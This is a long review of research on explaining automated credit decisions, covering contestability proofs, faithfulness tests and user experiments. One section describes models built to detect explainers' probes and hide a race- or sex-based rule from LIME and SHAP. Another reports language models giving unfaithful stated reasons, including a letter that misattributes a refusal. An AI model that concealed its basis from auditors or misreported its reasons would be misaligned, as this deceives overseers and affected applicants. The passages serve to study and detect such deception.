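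In an audit like this, low scores are more useful than high ones. If the decorator's letter scores zero for "address", the program has found nothing in it about her address, and someone should check whether she could have learned from it that she lost 30 points for her recent move. A high score might come from one clear sentence, several vague ones or a false one, so the auditor would still have to read the letter and compare it with the scorecard.

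## Mathematical results on what an explanation can establish

The CJEU ties the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision, so it matters what a refused applicant can validly conclude from a true explanation. Researchers have begun to treat this as a mathematical problem. A proof's conclusion holds wherever its assumptions do, so most of the disagreement is about whether the assumptions fit real lenders and models.

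### What makes a decision wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) analyses contestability from the position of a loan applicant who claims she would have repaid the loan.

To define "wrong", they compare three decisions about the same person, where 1 means approval:

| Decision | Rule | Whom the lender approves |
|---|---|---|
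| Normatively correct | d* = y | Everyone who would repay, and nobody else |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ | People whose true chance of repaying, given their features, is above the threshold |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ | People whose estimated chance, given the data on file, is above the threshold |

Here y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not, p(x) is the true share of people with features x who repay, and p̂ is the model's estimate of that share. The data on file, x̃, may contain mistakes. The threshold τ reflects how much risk the lender accepts. "Normative" refers to the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is morally good.

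A refusal can be supported by the evidence and still be wrong for the person refused. Suppose 30 of every 100 people with the decorator's features repay, and the lender requires a chance of repayment above 50%. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect for the 30 who would have repaid.

From these definitions, Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability, starting with the strongest grounds for reversing a refusal:

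- Normative contestability: the applicant would have repaid.
- Epistemic contestability: her true features warranted approval.
- Somewhere contestability: the model makes an epistemically incorrect decision for at least one set of features close to hers.
- Somewhere inaccuracy: the model's estimate is off for at least one set of features close to hers, even if the decision is right.

If the data on file are correct, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which implies somewhere inaccuracy. The reverse implications do not hold. Most models make errors somewhere, so an error near the applicant gives a lender little reason to reverse a decision.

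### Explanations combined with common sense

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas proposed that people could find mistakes by comparing an explanation with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a German credit dataset. Their model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances, so the model has evidently made a mistake. But the mistake could be either the refusal or the approval that the larger request would have received.

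The proofs show that this ambiguity is general. Each proof pairs an explanation method with a rule of thumb and assumes that the rule is right in the case at hand.

| Method | Rule of thumb | What a conflict establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | Somewhere contestability |
| LIME | More of a favourable feature should not lower a person's chances | Somewhere inaccuracy |
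| Anchors | Certain facts are enough to justify a decision | Somewhere contestability |

LIME's simple formula must also fit the model closely enough, and the anchor's conditions must overlap sufficiently with those of the rule.

An example shows how the proof for counterfactuals works. It comes from the researchers, with one number changed because theirs falls exactly on the model's cut-off. Suppose a lender uses a single feature x between 0 and 1, and a person's true chance of repaying equals x. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender should approve people with x above 0.5. Its badly trained model estimates the chance as 2x for people with x below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

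An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, and the lender refuses her. She learns from the counterfactual that the lender would have approved her at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. If people this close together should get the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong, which completes the proof. The true chances are 20% and 26%, so the lender should refuse both people. The approval at 0.26 is the mistake, and the applicant has no grounds for a reversal.

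Now suppose that 60% of people at both points repay. The refusal is then wrong, but the applicant receives the same counterfactual because the model is the same. An explanation describes how the model reaches its estimates. Whether a decision is correct also depends on how people actually behave, which the explanation doesn't cover.

This result covers explanations combined with general rules of thumb, but not explanations combined with facts the applicant knows. If the decorator's letter mentions a missed payment and she has never missed one, that contradiction is much more useful to her than a conflict with common sense.

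### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a lender's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision: wrong input data, neglected evidence, and conflicting predictions from equally good models.

For cases of wrong data, their theorem assumes that the model is correct. If the applicant proves her true data and the model would decide differently with them, the decision was epistemically incorrect. For the decorator, a missed payment recorded by mistake would be enough to reverse the decision, but an error of one year in her time at the address would not. The assumption favours the lender's model, but a lender can hardly dispute it while using the model to refuse people. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people their data and giving them "what-if" access, which lets them enter other values and see the result.

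Neglected evidence concerns features that the model does not use. A student whose essay is flagged by cheating-detection software might produce earlier drafts. A decorator applying for a loan might have signed contracts for next year's work, which the lender's scorecard does not consider. Freiesleben and colleagues support considering such evidence with a theorem that if a lender makes the best possible use of its data, considering additional features does not increase its normatively incorrect decisions on average.

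The proof assumes that the lender's threshold is the one that minimises mistakes, which is true in general only at 50%. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 82 of 100 similar applicants would repay. It approves them all and is wrong about 18. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 78% chance of repaying and the other 50 have an 86% chance. The lender now makes 46 mistakes, because it refuses the first group, 39 of whom would have repaid, and approves seven people in the second who will not. The lender is still better off financially if a bad loan costs four times as much as a lost customer, which is the ratio an 80% threshold implies, but those 39 people no longer get a loan. The theorem also assumes that the lender has the extra information about everyone, whereas applicants mostly send what helps them. A lender therefore has good reason to consider the decorator's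 contracts, but the theorem does not establish how much weight to give them.

Conflicting predictions arise because many different models can fit the same past data about equally well. Researchers call such a group of models a Rashomon set, and call it predictive multiplicity when the models disagree about a person. The differences can come from choices as arbitrary as the random numbers used in training. If the data on file are correct, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

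P(wrong decision) ≥ the smaller of P(approval) and P(refusal)

where the probabilities are over the models that the same training process could have produced. Suppose a lender trains 100 models in this way, and 70 of them refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. If she should be refused, 30 models are wrong, and if she should be approved, 70 are. The process therefore gets her case wrong at least 30% of the time.

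This bound cannot exceed 50%. It describes the training process rather than the refusal she received, which was entirely right if refusal is the correct answer. If all the models agreed, the bound would be zero, but they could all be making the same mistake. Predictive multiplicity is therefore a good reason for a human to review a case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than proof that the data was wrong. It also affects scorecards, since two cards with slightly different points can fit past customers equally well.

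Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people access to all this evidence already. The CJEU has not held that it gives them what-if access or access to the predictions of alternative models.

### Errors that a counterfactual can expose

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish information that could overturn a decision from information that is enough to trigger a review, and they require only the latter. By that standard, the applicant who could have borrowed 1,382 has a reasonable case for review, even though she cannot prove that her refusal was the mistake.

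In their analysis, counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination, a topic Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. "You would have had an interview if you were white" may be enough on its own, but other cases need more. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, did badly on employers' personality tests. He would need to know that a better result would have got him an interview, and would also need evidence that his condition did not affect his work.

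Software that searches for the smallest change might show such an applicant only the effect of an extra year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves an inadmissible feature, however large the change. Finding one can take many checks. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if both were. Checking every combination of changes takes three checks for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten, even if each characteristic has only one alternative.

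Counterfactuals help less when a model is accurate in general but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classes as at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, his risk would not be high if he ate meat, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual reveals the link between diet and fatigue, but he needs medical knowledge to see why it does not fit him.

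A counterfactual reveals errors in the data only by chance. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file for her. She will discover the error if the counterfactual happens to mention the ratio, but otherwise probably will not. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should ask her to check her record, as Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend.

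They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and the system. This would make it harder for a lender to choose a true but harmless explanation. The limit is necessary because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer other people's personal data.

For a simple model, the limit would have to be very low. The decorator's scorecard has only four numbers. Since she already knows her own score, three well-chosen queries would reveal the entire card if the lender returned scores. Answering only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less per query and would still settle a specific suspicion, such as whether the missed payment made the difference. But someone must first have that suspicion, and the case worker would be most valuable for raising it. Huang and Grote do not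 say how much of this expense is reasonable.

### Why feature attributions can be no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's SHAP value can be worthless for inferring how the result would change if the feature changed. The theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares it gives to the features add up to the difference between the person's result and the average. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get on its own.

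Suppose someone uses only the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the lowest chance of correctly answering "yes" across all possible models for which the answer is yes, and specificity is the equivalent for "no". The attribution guarantees nothing better than a coin toss, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, for a sum of 1.

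The reason is easiest to see with a model that uses only income, where income's SHAP value is the person's score minus the average score. Suppose two such models both give the decorator 572 points and have an average score of 640, so income's SHAP value is −68 in both. In one model, her score rises if she earns a little more, while in the other it falls at first and recovers only at much higher incomes. She cannot tell from the −68 which model the lender uses.

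The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a range of values around the person's own, with some comparison cases outside that range. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to take almost any shape away from the person's values, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The guarantee has to hold for every model of that type, so the models that break it could be rare. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a family of simple curves in which one number is chosen at random. The attribution had the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the curves. When they trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, SHAP was close to guessing in almost all tests, while LIME sometimes did much better on data in tables.

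The result need not hold for readable models. If the decorator knows that the lender uses a scorecard with fixed points per unit, she can divide income's share of −8 by the EUR 2,000 gap between her income and the average applicant's, and learn that each extra thousand euros adds 4 points. For very small changes, the model's slope at her position also gives a reliable answer.

Anyone with access to the model can instead query it repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries it takes to detect whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, for models whose output cannot change too abruptly. By their formula, five queries give a 92% chance of detection for one feature, but testing ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. No applicant would get nearly that many queries under Huang and Grote's proposal, so searches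 this broad are a task for auditors.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach similarly pessimistic conclusions about other methods. They note that an explanation that merely repeats the result is perfectly faithful but useless, so they look for a stricter test. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that the recipient must still consider possible. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set could fit random labels.

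If the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of any depth, neither SHAP nor an anchor with less than perfect precision is informative. SHAP becomes informative if she also knows a maximum depth. Counterfactuals are informative only if she knows a limit on how fast the model's output can change. SHAP is uninformative even for a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, as a scorecard does, if those effects can be arbitrarily complicated. A lender could therefore make its explanations more informative by disclosing such limits, or by vouching that an explanation also holds for similar applicants. Without such additions, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act.

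Their measure concerns the model's behaviour in general, which matters more to an auditor than to an applicant. A counterfactual that establishes the result for one set of inputs barely reduces the number of possible models. But if those inputs are the decorator's own application with the missed payment removed, that is the result she needs to know.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise researchers to define the task before looking for a method that solves it, but only 11% of the 617 papers covered in *Position* formally defined an objective for explanations. The papers came from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 20% emphasised theory, but their theory typically addressed side issues. Of all 617 papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included user studies. These shares are approximate because the language model that classified the papers agreed with the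 researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked.

### How much detail a number of queries can support

LIME and the most common version of SHAP work by masking, which means querying the model with stand-in values for some of a person's features. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat the process as communication over a noisy line, where each answer carries a limited amount of information about which features matter. The number of queries T must then satisfy

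T > log₂(number of possible explanations) / C

where C is the most information, in bits, that one query can provide. There are 4,845 ways to choose four important features out of 20, which amounts to 12.2 bits. If each query provides at most half a bit, the software needs at least 25 queries.

Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if an explanation demands more information per query than a limit, C, the chance that any algorithm gets it exactly right falls towards zero as the problem grows. Below that limit, a search through every possible combination almost always succeeds with enough queries. Practical methods need more queries than this ideal search. In a test with a photograph of an astronaut, 800 queries were enough to locate the face when the software divided the picture into about 60 regions, but not when it treated some 10,000 pixels separately. A lender that uses hundreds of features could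 similarly get more reliable reasons by combining the features into a few groups.

The calculation assumes that only a few features matter and that the model's output is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. A real scoring model's deviations from a weighted sum are not random, and Karakaya and Ercetin describe the noise as a worst case. A method that exploited the pattern in the deviations might need fewer queries, so "whatever the algorithm" holds only within their noise model. Their standard is also strict, because one wrong feature makes the whole explanation a failure. A scorecard has no deviations, so four suitable queries recover it completely.

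### Several explanations for several good models

If many models fit the data equally well, perhaps people should receive more than one explanation. Li (2026) argues this in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, using 10,000 simulated credit scores calculated from a known formula. Li trained five types of model on the scores, all with low error, and compared the average size of their SHAP values. Results for two of the five appear below.

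| | Credit inquiries | Length of history | Share of credit used | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |

The differences are modest. All five models rank inquiries first and history second, and two reverse the order of the other features. The differences do not show that any explanation is wrong about its own model, because the models may differ.

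Li also proves that an explanation simpler than the model can fail when the applicants change. The theorem assumes that the explanation is systematically wrong for some group, by at least δ on average. If a share λ of new cases comes from that group and the rest resemble the old ones, the explanation's additional error is at least λδ − ε₀, where ε₀ is a small allowance for the original fit. For example, if a simple explanation of a lender's model works for employees but not for the self-employed, it would become less accurate as more self-employed people applied. The theorem does not apply to a readable model that serves as its own explanation, because it has no such group.

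Li's remedy is to have a language model write a set of equally good explanations, combine them, and use them to improve the predictions. In this work, an explanation is faithful if it matches the true pattern in the data, but the decorator has a right to an account of the procedure her lender actually applied. Combining explanations of several models could produce an explanation that describes none of them. A set would help her more if the lender kept the explanations separate and told her, for instance, that 30 of 100 equally good models would have approved her.

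### Complete coverage and wrongful refusals

Suppose the lender sends all 3,000 people it refused a letter with true reasons and a correct counterfactual. Its delivery coverage and input coverage are both 100%. The letters would be identical whether 300 of these people would have repaid or none. The lender does not know how many would have repaid, because it can find out only by lending to a sample of the people it would otherwise refuse.

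To learn more, the lender would have to measure other things, such as how many refused applicants confirmed or corrected their data and how many refusals changed as a result. It could also train 100 alternative models and list the refused applicants who would be approved under at least 20 of them. The list would miss anyone for whom all the models make the same error, but a human reviewer could start with the applicants on it.

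## Tests of explanations against the models they describe

Proofs show the limits of what explanation methods can guarantee, but a lender also needs to know how its own method performs on its own model. It can test the method's faithfulness without human readers, as long as it can submit applications to the model and record the results.

### Four ways to test faithfulness

One test changes the features that the explanation names and measures how far the output moves:

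change(S) = f(x with the features in S replaced) − f(x)

Here f is the model, x is the applicant and S is the set of named features. A large change suggests that the explanation found features that mattered. Suppose one letter to the decorator names her missed payment and her time at the address, while another names her income and her time at the address. The scorecard gives her 572 points, and replacing the named values produces these scores:

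| Values used as replacements | Missed payment and address replaced | Income and address replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 632 (+60) | 610 (+38) |
| Applicants who barely passed | 582 (+10) | 602 (+30) |

The letter about the missed payment scores better when the test substitutes the average applicant's values, but the letter about income scores better when it substitutes the values of people who barely passed. A tester must therefore use the same comparison group as the explanation, or a true explanation can fail. Dembinsky and colleagues found versions of this test in 75 of the 362 publications they reviewed. Its main weakness with complex models is that the substituted values may describe a person who could not exist, and the model's output for such a person may mean little.

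If the explanation is itself a small model, like LIME's simple formula, a tester can run it and the original model on the same applications and count how often their decisions match. The tester also needs a baseline, because if a lender's model approves 70% of applications, a formula that approves everyone would match it 70% of the time.

A tester can also build a model with a known basis for its decisions, such as race alone, and check whether the explanation method finds it. Comparison with known answers is the most common approach in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, with 119 publications. However, a method that finds race in the artificial model may still give a wrong reason for a particular refusal by the lender's real model.

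Finally, a tester can generate an explanation for the same decision several times and check whether it changes. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs. A related test compares explanations for similar applicants. Stability matters because an applicant who asks twice should get the same answer. But it isn't evidence that the explanation is true, since a program that gave everyone the same reason would be perfectly stable.

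Explanations can also be unstable because the model itself is unstable. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a credit model on public data about 32,581 loan applications. Changing the model's inputs by about 1% moved its estimated risk of default by nearly 8 percentage points on average, so a faithful explanation should change too.

### Methods that disagree about the same decision

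For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

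The researchers turned these concerns into measures. One is feature agreement, the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. If SHAP's top three features are income, debts and age, and LIME's are income, age and postcode, feature agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure counts a shared feature only if its effect on the prediction has the same direction in both explanations.

Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network that rated criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of loan applicants, which has 20 features, compared with seven in the defendant dataset. But on photographs divided into regions, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement).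 The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

Recent work on credit also finds that explanation methods disagree. In Pratama and Tseng's study, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall but only one of their top three. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Pratama and Tseng had planned to average the two methods for a more reliable ranking, but concluded that the average was "not the consensus of anything". *XALIGN* (2026) also reports that LIME and two versions of SHAP do not always agree on whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output.

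The meaning of the disagreement is less settled. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that many of the methods compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". The paper proposes confirming that both methods explain the same output with the same features, comparing their reference values, and measuring sampling error before calling what remains a disagreement. This is a fair correction, and the decorator's scorecard supports it. But it doesn't help an applicant much, because she gets one letter, and its reasons still depend on a choice of method that she probably knows nothing about.

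### Models built to deceive LIME and SHAP

Many of the altered records that LIME and SHAP submit to a model look unlike any real person's data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building deceptive models with three parts: a biased rule that decided on race or sex alone, a harmless rule that used an unrelated feature, and a detector trained to recognise altered records. Each model applied the biased rule to records that looked real and the harmless rule to the rest, so LIME and SHAP mostly received the harmless rule's outputs.

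| Dataset and hidden cause | Cases in which LIME was fooled | Cases in which SHAP was fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants, race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities, racial composition | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants, sex | 91% | 85% |

The table shows how often the method failed to rank the hidden cause first. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 when applied to the openly biased model and zero when applied to the deceptive one. The deceptive models built to fool LIME matched the biased rule on every real case. Those built to fool SHAP matched it on only 75% to 91% of real cases, because SHAP's altered records look more realistic and the detector made more mistakes.

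Researchers have since partly fixed this weakness. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) introduced a way to detect the deception and improve the explanations. The method worked better for SHAP than for LIME and did not cover models that deceive only occasionally. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the experiment that used data on defendants and found that some combinations of SHAP and LIME were better at exposing the hidden bias. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presented a different method that was immune to certain attacks of this kind.

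These defences address one form of deception. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes another, in which a vendor wants to use a protected feature without an auditor noticing. The vendor groups the values of a continuous feature into ranges chosen to lower the protected feature in SHAP's ranking. Patel's results suggest that this takes deliberate effort. When Patel grouped the values of one feature without trying to deceive anyone, many SHAP values changed considerably, but the rankings hardly moved and the top three features typically stayed the same.

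A general fix looks unlikely. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fair-looking explanations can conceal an unfair model, even if its predictions are public, when an auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and does not inspect the model. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore start with the model's decisions. In Slack and colleagues' models, a simple comparison of real outcomes by race would have revealed the discrimination that the explanations concealed.

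### Explainers with an interest in the outcome

A lender does not need to build a deceptive model to get a convenient explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, separate cooperative settings, such as developers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may contest it. In an adversarial setting, the bank has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to attack. Bordt and colleagues measured how much choice it has:

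- On the German loan data, with a common type of complex model, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another, in a test on a typical applicant.
- On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain them quite differently even where they agreed.
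- In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the comparison group moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to the other.

The 94% result is also a reason to be careful about testing explanations by how often a small model agrees with a large one, because two models can agree on nearly every decision for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) supports this. It compares SHAP explanations only where different types of model make the same prediction, and still finds substantial differences between the explanations.

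Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings. They argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but a less convincing reason to stop testing explanations, because the CJEU has since held that affected people have a right to an explanation of the procedure actually applied. An authority that enforces this right has to check what the controller told the person, and it cannot do so with fairness statistics.

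Their claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason is also compatible with some explanations being false. The decorator's lender can choose among several true counterfactuals, but "we would have approved an income of EUR 30,000" is wrong, and one query to the model would prove it. The remaining problem is that the lender can select which true explanation to give. It could reduce this problem by fixing its method and comparison group in advance and stating both in the letter. Bordt and colleagues showed that explainers can choose selectively, but did not measure how often companies do so.

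### Reasons written by language models

Testers usually check a language model's stated reasons by adding a hint to the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes to match it, and then looking for the hint in the reasoning. For example, a lender could add "another bank has already refused this applicant" to a file. If the model switches to a refusal but writes only about income, its stated reasons omit the sentence that changed the result.

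Models often fail this test. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When these models used a hint, they revealed it in only 1% to 20% of cases. The paper also cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 models by Young, which found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. The two studies tested different models, so the higher figures do not show an improvement over time. The paper also reports that a common form of training that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

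Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably did not depend on that step. The results vary with the model and the task. One study that the paper cites suggests that a model's internal drafts may be more faithful than the text it shows to users, which is normally all an applicant would see.

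*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning in these studies tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. In other cases, models keep writing long after they have reached an answer. A model may be able to decide a routine credit refusal without the reasoning, so its written reasons could be least reliable in the kind of case that produces many refusal letters.

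A lender can calculate feature attributions and use a language model only to put them into words, rather than asking the model for its own reasons. Pratama and Tseng built such a system and audited one of its texts. The applicant earned USD 92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The loan amount contributed by far the most to the estimated 94% risk of default, but the text didn't mention it. The text attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and loan purpose, although all three had lowered the estimate. Anyone who believed this would try to earn more, although the obvious remedy was to request a smaller loan.

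This single case gives no error rate, and the language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Pratama and Tseng's remedy applies to larger models too. Before sending a text, the software checks that the text names only features from the supplied list, gives each one the right direction, and includes the most important one. If a text fails, the system sends a fixed template instead. These checks need little computation and would have stopped this text, but they only compare the text with the SHAP attributions, so a text that accurately reports misleading attributions would still pass.

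### Counting supporting and contradicting evidence

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, asked how much of the available evidence a language model's explanation mentions. The model DeepSeek-R1 classified more than 100,000 texts and explained each answer. Patil also trained simple word-counting classifiers on the same tasks and used them to find the words in each text that counted most strongly for and against a label. Coverage was the share of these words that appeared in the explanation. With up to five words on each side, one of the classifiers gave these averages:

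| Texts | Answer | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entries | Correct | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| | Wrong | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| News articles | Correct | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| | Wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | Correct | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| | Wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |

Explanations of correct answers mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones in all three sets. A company could use this pattern to pick out doubtful answers for review. It is a weak test of faithfulness because the words come from a different model, as Patil acknowledges. The simple classifier sorts words by whether they support or contradict the label it predicts. If DeepSeek-R1 chose another label and accurately cited the words that led to that choice, those words could count as contradicting, and a faithful explanation would get a bad score.

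Patil also deleted words from the news articles to see whether they affected DeepSeek-R1's answers. Accuracy was 85.4% after deleting random words, 84.8% after deleting supporting words and 87.7% after deleting contradicting ones. The contradicting words evidently lowered accuracy somewhat, but the supporting words made so little difference that mentioning them is poor evidence of what drove an answer.

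### Explanations that nobody can read

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be unreadable. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examined the charts that SHAP and LIME software draws for text in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which are written from right to left. The attributions were correct, but the charts showed the letters in the wrong order. In Arabic, Persian and Urdu, where letters within a word are joined, the charts also broke the words apart.

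Zia and Malik measured the damage by drawing 200 words per language as chart labels and running text-recognition software on them. The character error rate is the number of character corrections needed to recover a word, divided by the word's length, so zero is perfect and a rate near one means the software got almost every character wrong.

| Language | Older plotting software | Version released in June 2026 | Older version with Zia and Malik's correction |
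|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.147 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.344 | 0.361 |

The remaining errors in Hebrew and Urdu come mainly from the recognition software, which also misreads correctly drawn words in those languages. The June update therefore fixed most of the problem for anyone who installed it, but it broke a workaround that many programmers had adopted. Charts that used it had been readable in Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, but after the update their error rates rose above 0.8 without any warning. Zia and Malik's correction works with both versions, but it turns the labels into images, which a blind person's screen reader cannot read.

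The study had no human participants, so it does not show how much a fluent reader could have guessed. Still, the GDPR requires information to be intelligible. A controller that checked only its input coverage and SHAP values would have missed the problem, but looking at one chart with someone who reads Urdu would have revealed it.

### Other people's data in an explanation

Explanations can also reveal information about people other than the recipient. The usual test is a membership inference attack, in which the tester tries to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Membership alone would be sensitive if the model were trained on people who had defaulted. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick ran such attacks using feature attributions and found that those calculated from a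 model's gradients could leak significant information about who was in the training data.

An explanation can reveal personal data even if nobody attacks the system. A lender can check whether a counterfactual describes a real past customer by searching its records for exact matches. Averages over small groups can also reveal personal data. Suppose a lender writes to an applicant that those who barely passed earned EUR 33,000 on average, and there were only two of them. A reader who knows that one earned EUR 30,000 can work out that the other earned EUR 36,000.

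Zia and Malik's system can send the original text and its attributions to an outside company's language model, which turns them into a short explanation in the reader's language. They note that an operator handling personal data would need either to run a model on its own computers or to have an agreement covering the transfer.

### When the tests disagree with each other

Two tests of faithfulness can rank the same methods differently. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compare fidelity error with relevance error. Fidelity error measures how far a simple formula's output is from the model's across many similar cases. Relevance error measures how often people who match the explanation get a different result, so an anchor's relevance error is one minus its precision.

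In experiments by Koriche and colleagues, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own methods, but it consistently had a higher relevance error. LIME's formula did not have to match the model's output for the person whose case it was explaining, which helped it fit the outputs for everyone else. Koriche and colleagues designed their methods with relevance in mind, so the lower relevance error of those methods is unsurprising. But a formula that gets a person's own case wrong is a poor choice for explaining her refusal, even if it fits her neighbours well.

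There is also no agreed passing score for these tests. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few of the measures they reviewed come with clear thresholds for a good explanation. A lender could run several tests and report only the one its explanation method passed, so it should choose the test before seeing the results. The test should also fit the question the applicant needs answered.

A method might pass all these tests and still leave out what a person most needs to know. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a record of a past default ranked sixteenth of 17 features, and the applicant's loan grade ranked second. The grade partly reflects past defaults, so the separate record added little to the model. A letter that gave the grade as a main reason and left out the default would be faithful, and changing the default record alone would barely change the output. But an applicant with someone else's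 default on her file would not learn from the words "loan grade" that she should check for that error.

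## Experiments on whether people understand explanations

Researchers also give explanations to people and see what they can do with them, because tests on a model cannot show how people will read a letter. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest of these experiments, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. It tested four ways of explaining a credit card decision on 8,860 adults.

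### Four letters about the same decisions

Participants imagined that they had applied for the card. They saw an applicant's profile, the lender's decision and a letter about the algorithm that had helped to make it, and then accepted or challenged the decision. Everyone judged the same five cases, but the researchers randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of letter:

- The data-centric letter listed every item of data available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants, but did not say which items mattered.
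- The features-based letter listed only the items the algorithm had used, how important each one was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- The combined letter added sources and averages to the features-based letter.
- The fourth letter added the exact rule behind the decision to the combined letter.

Two of the decisions were correct, an approval and a refusal, and the other three were mistaken refusals. In one, the lender had the wrong data, and the letter mentioned a debt collection account that was not in the profile. In another, the algorithm had considered only debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the last, it had considered several items but not an income of £280,000.

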